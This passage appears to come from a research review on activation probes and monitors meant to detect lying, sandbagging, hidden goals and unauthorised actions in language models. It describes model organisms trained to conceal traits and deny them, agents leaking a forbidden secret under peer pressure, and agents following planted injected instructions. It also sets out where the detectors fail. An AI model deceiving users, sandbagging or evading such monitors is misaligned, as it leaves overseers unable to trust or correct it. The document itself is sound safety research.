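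A language model acted as auditor and compared each report with the record up to that point. The results of code that an agent ran at turn t counted as known only from turn t + 1, when the agent had seen them, so omitting them earlier did not count as deception. Neither did honestly reporting a failure. The auditor distinguished three kinds of misleading report: falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a known and important fact) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

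This avoids much of the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe, because the label no longer depends on what the model intended. It also changes what the label means, since an agent that claims success out of habit gets the same label as one that plans to mislead.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of misleading report and scored each run by its highest token score, because an average would dilute a short lie in a long transcript. On real runs by Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. But with a cutoff that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 runs with a falsification. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

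These figures are compatible because an AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, and strict ones count for very little. A cutoff can catch 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the AUROC is 0.979, as long as no more than about seven of the 295 other runs score above that cutoff. A few harmless runs with very high scores are enough to make a strict cutoff nearly useless. The results also provide little evidence about concealment and equivocation, since only two of the 39 deceptive runs in the combined test lacked a falsification.

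A more important limitation for the question of internal representations is that the researchers had no access to Gemini's activations. They instead fed the finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed its activations. The probe therefore shows that GLM's activations carry information about a false report when GLM reads one. It can't show whether Gemini represented the failed deletion correctly and misreported it, or represented the deletion as done.

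### Different properties behind the same labels

In these tests, activations clearly contain information that separates the labelled groups. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. It is harder to tell which property a probe has detected when several fit the same labels.

One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are the same in both, and only the background information in the prompt makes the answer deceptive. Their best probe used only the activations for the answer and still reached an AUROC of 0.992. This is encouraging because it shows that the activations for a sentence can carry information about the situation in which the model says it, which any tool for detecting misplaced representations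 would need. However, the test set is small, and its format resembles the training data, where the honest and deceptive examples also differed only in the prompt.

Yoo and Skapars examined what a probe trained on role-play relies on in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the 100 directions along which the activations varied most and had a language model describe each one from the examples at its two extremes. Several of the directions the probe weighted most heavily had descriptions such as forceful phrasing, or an explicit "No" as opposed to an admission. Liars in role-play scenarios often deny things forcefully, but so do people telling the truth. These descriptions are only suggestive, because the researchers did not remove the directions to see what changed.

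Bajwa and Poesio built probes for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, for example that Bishkek is in Germany. Agreement is appropriate when the claim is true, so the label appears to depend on context. To stop a probe from simply detecting agreement, the dataset includes honest agreements, which make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples of the same kind and 0.879 on arithmetic.

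A probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above 71% of the others and level with the remaining 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, 0.879 is hardly better. Agreement alone cannot explain the higher score of 0.976, but detecting false statements could, because every sycophantic reply in the dataset is false and every other reply is true. A probe that detected only false statements could score a perfect 1.0. To tell whether a probe detects sycophancy or just falsehood, researchers would need to test it on false answers to users who had expressed no opinion.

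## Probe tests that vary the setting

Researchers can test which of two properties a probe detects, such as sycophancy or falsehood, by varying the behaviour and its setting separately and seeing which change moves the score. For a fiction probe, they could rewrite a parent's question about a medicine with quotation marks and a dramatic opening, and rewrite a scene from a novel as a plain request. If the score rises for the dramatic question and falls for the plain scene, the probe detects literary style rather than fiction.

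### Separating purpose from layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this kind of test to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout. To separate layout from purpose, Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' messages in benchmark layouts, and used opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset to stand in for casual test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation.

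| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a test dataset | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark layout | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the layout in all four rows. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the prompts in the two training sets. Formality does not explain it either, because the probe almost never classified users' messages as evaluation when they had an academic tone but lacked the benchmark layout.

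The recovery in the last column is less convincing than it looks because Devbunova trained and tested the second probe on the same four sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source. The opening line of a casual dialogue need not contain any sign of a test, and a probe that classifies all such lines as evaluation may have learned only the style of those dialogues. A stricter test would leave one source out of training.

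Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical and varied only the words around it. Six framings presented the text as an evaluation and six as ordinary use, which made 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activation under one framing from the average under the other, and measured how well the resulting direction separated 400 new prompts. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size, and Noël reproduced both trends on the same four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 for one pair of framings and −0.82 for another that differed only in how it described ordinary use.

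Correlations over four models are fragile, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test prompts. The directions also changed with the framing. Directions from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different framings averaged 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score. More test prompts would barely improve a comparison between models, because most of the error comes from how each model responds to each framing. Researchers would need to average over many framings instead.

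### The same lie in another style

Deception probes have a similar weakness. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained them on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar's probes did about as well on clean data as those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.998 or above, but their performance collapsed across eight changes of style.

Kumar then trained probes on examples in varied styles, and they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from training. The activations had therefore contained the information, but the original probes had tied it to the style of their training examples. Training on varied styles also removed an apparent disadvantage of larger models, which had come from the narrow training data.

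To explain the fragility, Kumar tested several accounts of how models encode deception. One was that the probes detect only entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes detect more than entropy. Another was that deception lies along a single direction. Probes restricted to one dimension reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more recovered the signal, even though no set of dimensions qualified as a statistically significant deception subspace. These results are compatible, because several signals can each be too weak to distinguish from chance and still be reliable together. They make it less likely that anyone will find a single "deception direction" to read or remove. A probe that combines many weak signals also has more chances to include some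 that come from the setting rather than the deception.

The speaker's identity can be one of those clues. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detectors used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent finished text, rather than the model's own activations. They caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

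The detectors had learned to tell which model wrote the text, since they could also separate one model's honest answers from another's. Lin and colleagues found a related problem in monitors that read transcripts. These monitors tended to give wrong answers higher suspicion scores, but honest models also give wrong answers on hard questions, just as sandbagging models do. An alternative that checks a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%, so the signal does seem to exist, although the detectors had not found it.

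### From recognising a situation to predicting an action

A similar confusion can arise when researchers compare the activations of a model that has had harmful training with those of the original. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, examined such a comparison as one of three methods for predicting harmful behaviour. They propose pre-action tests for claims about internal readings. To pass, a reading must identify harmful text or a harmful tool action before the model generates it, work across scenarios and actions, and be specific to the concept it supposedly measures. None of the three methods passed.

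For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000). But the reading never crossed its alarm threshold in the 143 contexts they audited just before the assistant's turn. It also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the researchers supplied the start of an unsafe response and the model continued the same way. The model version stays the same throughout a conversation, so identifying it is not enough to show when the model is about to do something harmful. These results don't rule out slightly higher scores in the unsafe cases, so a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

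Fomin and colleagues read Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of an unsafe opening and tried to predict what the model would do next. The activations identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, five of the six pairings showed no positive transfer.

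An AUC of 0.801 is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can achieve much of it by recognising the subject of the prompt. Suppose a model continues unsafely on 80% of prompts about hacking and 30% of prompts about medicine, with equal numbers of each. A probe that only distinguished hacking from medicine would have an AUC of about 0.75. It could not identify which hacking prompts lead to unsafe continuations, and it would be useless on a third subject.

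The last method used emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that correspond to emotion concepts. Fomin and colleagues used them to read and steer the model in a scenario where it could use tools to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion, but no earlier reading could predict an action that depended on later information. A language model computes each activation only from the text so far, so when two versions of the scenario began identically, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first input that differed. The steering evidence also weakened when the researchers compared the emotion vectors with learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. If steering with "weather" also changes what the model does, a change after steering with an emotion is weaker evidence about that emotion's role.

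Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, hold the situation constant more strictly. They studied agents that read documents containing an instruction planted by a third party, which an agent may or may not follow. They replayed each run up to the point where the agent first encountered the instruction, then let it continue several times from there. The continuations from each run start with the same activations, so a probe that reads only those activations can't distinguish the continuations that end in harm from those that don't, and its AUC within each run is exactly 0.5.

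The usual AUC can hide this because it also compares runs from different starting points:

AUC_pooled = κ · AUC_within + (1 − κ) · AUC_between

Here κ is the share of compared pairs that come from the same starting point. If κ is 0.1, a probe that ranks starting points with an AUC of 0.95 but cannot distinguish runs from the same point (AUC 0.5) has a pooled AUC of 0.905. Such a probe detects risky situations but not what the agent will do in a given run.

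How much Fomin and colleagues' contrast between situation and action matters depends on the model. When Qwen3-8B acted without first writing out any reasoning, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes, so the situation largely determined what the agent would do. The contrast matters less there, because a probe that identified the situation perfectly would predict most actions. With reasoning switched on, the share fell to 62%, and more of the outcome depended on what the model wrote next. Jia and colleagues had expected probes on activations to beat text classifiers early in this reasoning. In the first fifth, the probes ranged from 0.07 worse to 0.03 better, depending on the setting.

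### Evidence that some probes transfer

The failures so far could mean that activations lack a general signal, or that probes pick up the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars found evidence for the second explanation. Their role-play probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.874 when the trader denied having inside information, 0.706 on the trader's report and only 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then searched the 100 directions, called principal components, that they had already described in words. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on the new scenario, while fitting the probe's weights only to role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on underperformance, nearly as high as for probes trained on those scenarios.

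Role-play examples can therefore produce a probe that transfers if someone knows which directions to keep. The search chose them using labels from the new scenarios. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without those labels, by having the language model that described each component rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the report, closing 78% of the gap to the search, but only 0.662 on underperformance, closing 25%.

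A component can also improve a deception probe in more than one scenario without having any obvious connection to deception, so transfer is limited evidence of what the component represents. One of the components that the search chose for both of the harder scenarios mainly separates language about medical leave from language about project status. It may cancel out some irrelevant variation, or it may have helped by luck.

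*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) is the most direct response to Fomin and colleagues. In its setup, two AI agents share a workspace. One, the target, holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, that its operator has told it never to share. The other, its peer, asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. The target often refuses several times and then gives in, for instance after the peer describes the request as a routine handoff between agents.

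Raghav's probe reads the last token of the prompt each time the system calls the target model, before the model writes anything. Leaking calls are compared only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round, so a probe that detected only that a peer was applying pressure, or that the episode was at an early stage, would score an AUROC of 0.5. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.98. With a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in harmless episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaks. When each scenario was left out of training in turn, the AUROC was still 0.96. On gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it replies, the same kind of probe scored 0.82 on new episodes, and one that read the private reasoning scored 0.91.

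These warnings come very late. In development episodes with Qwen3-32B, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for predicting a leak one call ahead. It was 0.53, close to chance, for predicting whether an episode would end in a leak.

Most of the signal is also available without activations. Raghav trained a simple text classifier on the same labelled calls, using only words and word pairs. It scored 0.96 on the new Qwen episodes, which matches the probe within the margin of error. A commercial monitoring model that was not trained on these labels scored 0.75. If Raghav had compared the probe only with that monitor, most of the benefit of training on labelled data would have looked like a benefit of reading activations.

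Raghav then changed whether the disclosure was allowed. Replaying the leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing did not change their median score, although the replayed prompts still contained the target's earlier refusals. In new Qwen episodes, the probe flagged 97–100% of disclosures made right after the target had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed them. It flagged 61% of the other forbidden disclosures and 33% of the other permitted ones. Raghav says the probe mostly detects a coming disclosure. It predicts the action well but is much worse at distinguishing situations that warrant it from those that don't.

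### Training on the authorised twin

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a probe using pairs of tasks in which one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, decides whether an agent may take a critical action. For example, an agent might grant someone access in both versions but have authorisation in only one. The negative examples included the same action in the authorised version, a contrast that Raghav's training data lacked, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the action alone.

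Before the agents had seen the deciding fact, monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51, as expected, because the two versions were still identical. The probe's AUROC for predicting a later violation was 0.58 right after the fact appeared and 0.941 when the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act. Across four families of open models, the probe flagged 84 to 98% of violations, but also wrongly flagged 7 to 14% of authorised critical actions.

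Fayyazi and colleagues interpret the signal as the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. That may be right, but the agent has also read the permission as text, and its activations could carry that wording without the agent relying on it. Text monitors did about as well as the probe here. The probe scored 0.007 higher than a trained text classifier, a difference that did not pass the planned test, and 0.022 lower than a language model that read the agent's reasoning. Whether the signal reflects a belief or only the wording matters little to an operator who wants to stop unauthorised actions, but it is the main uncertainty about what the agent represents.

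### Differences in design

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure success. Fomin and colleagues counted threshold crossings for their Qwen direction, whereas most of the favourable results are AUROCs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) also shows how much these measures can differ. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of cases with a false alarm budget of 5%. On another benchmark, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold. A monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would have about a 9% chance of raising no alarm on 23 such cases, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate.

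Repeated readings add to the problem by making it more likely that an episode contains a false alarm. Raghav's probe flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where Qwen never gave in, but those episodes typically had 23 scored calls, and 59% of the episodes contained at least one false alarm. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm sends one message to a reviewer, but it would be far too high if each alarm stopped the agent.

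The studies also differ in how far the test setting is from the training setting. Raghav's six scenarios protect different secrets but share one task template, so a new scenario still closely resembles the old ones. Fomin and colleagues moved their Llama probes between subject areas, and Yoo and Skapars moved from role-play to deliberate underperformance, where most of the improvement depended on labels from the new scenario. A probe that passes Raghav's test could easily fail either of the others.

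Timing explains the decline within Raghav's results but explains less about Fomin and colleagues' Llama probes, which also read the activations right before the continuation. How closely each study matched its situations may be a better explanation. Two of Raghav's calls can share a scenario and round but contain different messages from the peer, one more persuasive than the other. The text classifier's success in the Qwen tests, where it read only the latest message, suggests that these differences matter. Raghav's comparison rules out a probe that merely detects pressure, but not one that detects an especially effective request. Qwen3-32B also ran without reasoning, and if it resembles the smaller Qwen model that Jia and colleagues tested, the prompt may have largely determined the outcome before the probe read the activations.

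For representations that are wrong for their context, the most important difference between the studies is probably what the probes were trained to distinguish. All of Raghav's training examples came from episodes that forbade disclosure, so tracking permission would not have helped a probe fit the labels. It would have helped with Fayyazi and colleagues' labels, and their probe largely separated authorised from unauthorised actions. The studies differ in other ways, including their models and tasks, so this comparison cannot prove that the choice of training examples explains the different results. Raghav proposes training detectors on permitted and forbidden disclosures of the same value. Those examples would need to include an agent that repeatedly refuses to share a secret it is allowed to share, because in Raghav's episodes nobody had to press for a permitted disclosure.

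## Models trained to have a known hidden trait

It is hard to label what a model believed, but researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a known trait into it. If they train a model to assume that every user is a woman and to deny making this assumption when asked, they know the denial is false even though nothing in its wording shows it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. The known trait gives them a standard of truth that they can't get from activations alone.

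That standard holds only if the training produced a belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically, and in neither case would it be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A detector that finds no lie in these models may therefore be correct.

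Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each trait, they wrote instructions that described it and told the model to deny it. They collected replies written under those instructions, including the reasoning, and had another model make small corrections. Then they deleted the instructions and trained the original model on the remaining text. One of the models writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

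The training examples included reasoning, so the models might only be reciting it. To check, the researchers gave the gender models tasks unlike those in training, such as translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on the older Qwen relied on the planted gender in 60% of such cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. A model trained to underperform on maths questions in English (the "maths sandbagger") reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These results are good signs that the trained beliefs affect more than the denials rehearsed in training.

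Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. A benchmark built this way can only contain lies that some method can detect. Here, that method was reading the chain of thought.

### Knowing falsehoods

The largest attempt to train lie-detecting probes comes from the safety organisation FAR.AI. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the word "deception", which depends on intent, and define a narrower target. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement s for which

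Bel(¬s | C)

meaning that the model believes s to be false in the context C that precedes the reply. A misleading but true statement does not count. A statement that happens to be true does count if the model believes it is false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- **Evidence in the conversation.** If a tool reports that a payment failed and the model then tells the user that it went through, anyone reading the transcript can label the reply.
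- **The model's answer without pressure.** In one of their tests, a model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten. The researchers then add a note that the answer key marks a different option. If the model argues for that option and later says it would have chosen it anyway, they count this as a falsehood.
- **Training.** The model has learned to reproduce a body of text that it could reproduce well only by taking the statement as true.

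A falsehood is called contextual if the evidence against it is in the conversation, and introspective otherwise. A careful reader can catch a contextual falsehood, but catching an introspective one requires knowledge of the model, so activations might reveal something that the visible text does not. Training is the weakest of the three grounds because the model may have learned to produce the text by reflex.

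The FIBS dataset (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. It uses contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts because those labels hold for any competent model. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to a conversation from an existing dataset. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or dishonest, but only the final reply determines the label. A model that lies and then confesses is therefore labelled honest, while one that tells the truth and then claims to have lied is labelled dishonest. Earlier deception probes sometimes flagged confessions as deceptive, and training on FIBS directly penalises that mistake.

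Another 18% of the transcripts come from settings where games, pressure or disreputable characters led models to lie in their own words. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of all labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include any reasoning, and most of the settings are artificial.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe on this data. All of them read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model:

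| Probe | What it reads | How it combines the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token near the end | A linear probe on each layer, then an average |
| MLP ensemble | The same token | The same, with a hidden layer in each probe |
| Covariance probe | Every token of the last exchange | Compresses the activations, then uses their average and how they vary together |
| Axial probe | Every token of the last exchange | A small transformer that links tokens, then layers |

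On a 27-billion-parameter model, the linear ensemble has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million. The axial probe is large enough to memorise a great deal, so its score on new kinds of falsehood matters far more than its score on FIBS.

To score a transcript, the researchers often append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply both possible replies:

contrast = s(transcript + "Yes.") − s(transcript + "No.")

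Here, s is the probe's score. After a lie, "Yes." is false and "No." is true, so the contrast should be high, whereas it should be low after an honest answer. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as talk about lying, cancels out.

In tests on agents with a secret second task, the best of these probes did about as well as language models that read the agents' actions, and often somewhat better. The model organisms are a harder test of what a probe detects, because the answer isn't in the visible text.

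### A goal that only some customers activate

Hollinsworth and colleagues built one model organism to test whether a probe could distinguish between identical denials made in two different contexts. The model's instructions end with a line stating whether the user is an enterprise customer or a free one. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, the model steers them towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out these processors. With free customers, it behaves like the original model. In both cases, it denies having a hidden goal.

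The researchers trained the model to imitate the original model. For free customers, both models received the same instructions. For enterprise customers, the original also had instructions to promote Bird Labs and hide that it was doing so. The model in training never saw those extra instructions but had to match the resulting replies, including the reasoning. After training, it recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 test questions from enterprise customers and on none of 159 from free customers.

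For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With a cutoff that flagged 2% of the honest answers, it caught 94% of the lies. The researchers had removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, so the probe could not have found the goal there. For free customers, the AUROC on denials of the Bird Labs goal fell to 0.745, and the same cutoff flagged only 2% of them.

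Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the customer's tier activates a persona, and that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. This fits the training, which kept the model close to the original for free customers. The result also supports a more modest reading, that something related to the goal is active in one context and mostly inactive in the other. The model's weights contain the goal in both tiers, so whether the free-tier denial is true depends on whether "you" in the question refers to the persona or the whole model.

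An AUROC of 0.745 is still well above chance, so some trace of the goal may remain for free customers. But the probe may also be responding to the subject of the questions, since those about Bird Labs mention suppliers and the others mention gender or maths. Subject alone cannot explain the enterprise result. In a separate comparison, two model organisms denied having a goal that only one of them had, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

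This is some of the clearest evidence that activations can distinguish two uses of the same words by whether the context warrants them. It also means that an auditor who asked about hidden goals only as a free customer would get a low score from a probe that was working properly.

### The maths sandbagger

The other seven model organisms in this test came from Cooney and colleagues. The table gives AUROCs for separating each model's lies about its own trait from its honest denials of traits it lacks.

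| Planted trait | Axial probe | Model's own answer | Axial probe after an example of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' ideas | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
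| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

With a cutoff that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the probe caught only 13 of the maths sandbagger's 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right, because the model may not have believed in that context that it had the goal. They note that this model tends to write in its reasoning "I am trained to" underperform, whereas the gender models write "I know" the user's gender. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It reached 0.80 on the sandbagger, its lowest result on any of the eight, and caught 18 of the 282 lies.

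In a follow-up, they put an example of the trait earlier in the conversation. The sandbagger answered a maths question badly before someone asked whether it underperformed. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers think the example made the model believe it had the goal. But the example was also evidence against the model's denial, which made the lie more like the contextual falsehoods the probe had trained on. The AUROC may therefore have risen because the contradiction was visible, rather than because the model gained a belief it had lacked.

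Other evidence counts against the idea that the model lacked the belief. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's reasoning stated the hidden trait, so the sandbagger had written that it underperforms just before denying it. They then removed that reasoning, and the model may not have reconstructed the belief from the shortened transcript. But the AUROC was still only about 0.70 when they left the reasoning in and asked no follow-up question. If a high score is taken to mean that the model is lying and a low score that it lacks the belief, no result can count against the probe. The researchers used the activation oracle to try to avoid this circular reasoning, but it read activations from the same input.

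The "own answer" column in the table raises a different problem. It comes from asking the model whether it responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two replies:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this number and 0.908 for the axial probe. At the 2% cutoff, they caught a median of 39% and 40% of lies, respectively. A model can answer "Yes" every time and still give "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer, which is enough to rank the answers. On these models, millions of extra parameters added little to what could be detected from the model's own output probabilities. A probe could still help if later training taught a model to control those probabilities, but these tests did not include such a model.

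### Why another test found weak probes

Cooney and colleagues tested their own model organisms with three detectors that read activations or output probabilities, and the results were poor. The first was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The third, Did-You-Lie, was a new probe that reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?". The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing would score 0.5.

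| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, planted traits | AUROC, planted traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two probes ranked the answers equally well, so a badly placed cutoff explains why one of them did little better than guessing. The researchers had set each cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and planted lies evidently score differently from anything in ordinary chat. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the original test of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, they also found a discrepancy in the released code that set the probe's cutoff. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%, below the 95 to 99% first reported.

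Did-You-Lie did much better when the researchers gave a model the gender trait through instructions instead of training, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.85. This suggests that training the trait in weakens the signal, not the kind of lie. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the planted traits, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

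Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with Did-You-Lie on the same seven traits and report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The probe's design explains much of this gap, since their own single-layer linear probes scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The training data, questions and choice of models also differed, and the researchers have not separated those effects.

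The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The figure of 0.94 comes from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning, which states the trait. On the two gender models, the axial probe averaged 0.95 with the reasoning included. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 when the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, and Did-You-Lie scored about 0.83. The papers also use different measures. A detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of Did-You-Lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the detector's cutoff using honest answers from the same model organism, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which answers were honest. Both papers' results are consistent with probes that rank planted lies fairly well but miss most of them at a strict cutoff.

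### Answers produced in an unusual way

All these probes test for a property chosen in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection is broader. It tests whether the model produced an answer in the usual way for that kind of input, which is close to testing whether a representation fits its context. It needs only examples of normal processing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The researchers trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names, as examples of normal behavior, then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

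A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation h lies from the normal average μ, relative to how much normal activations vary:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose an activation has two unrelated entries with standard deviations of 4 and 1. An activation that differs from the average by 8 in the first entry alone has a distance of 8/4 = 2. One that differs by 4 in the first and 3 in the second has a distance of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2. The second activation is closer to the average in ordinary distance but more anomalous, because the second entry usually varies little.

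The researchers tried several alternatives. The local outlier factor compares the density of activations around a given activation with the density around its neighbours. Another score counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the current input but were never active on the normal examples. A third group of methods is based on attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to the choice between "Yes" and "No". Of these, attribution most directly addresses how the model produced its answer.

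On each of five arithmetic tasks, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on both models. On other tasks, the results depended on the model. For questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 on Mistral and 0.581 on Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. For judging the sentiment of a text, neither model's best score exceeded 0.76. Some of Llama's other low scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned the faulty rule well enough for there to be an anomaly. Each score above is for the best of many detectors, chosen using the test labels. A single detector, the local outlier factor on activations, averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

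On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.807 where they would differ. It could flag a faulty process behind a correct answer, which checking the answer could not do. But a detector that responded only to the name would show the same pattern. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that used only one name of each kind, which suggests that the detectors had partly relied on the name.

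Unusual processing can also be appropriate. A detector trained on ordinary medical questions might flag an answer to a worried parent because a pattern associated with villains' speech was active, even if nobody had thought to look for that pattern. It might also flag the first question in Welsh. Johnston and colleagues had a similar problem with a set of science questions. Nearly all the easy examples had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so correct answers in the test also looked unlike the training examples.

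### Activations described in words

An anomaly score doesn't explain why an alarm was raised. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description, so an investigator can find a concept without having thought of it beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

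An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a short prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes a description of several hundred tokens at most. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt version, the aim is to minimise

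L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the correct activation is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

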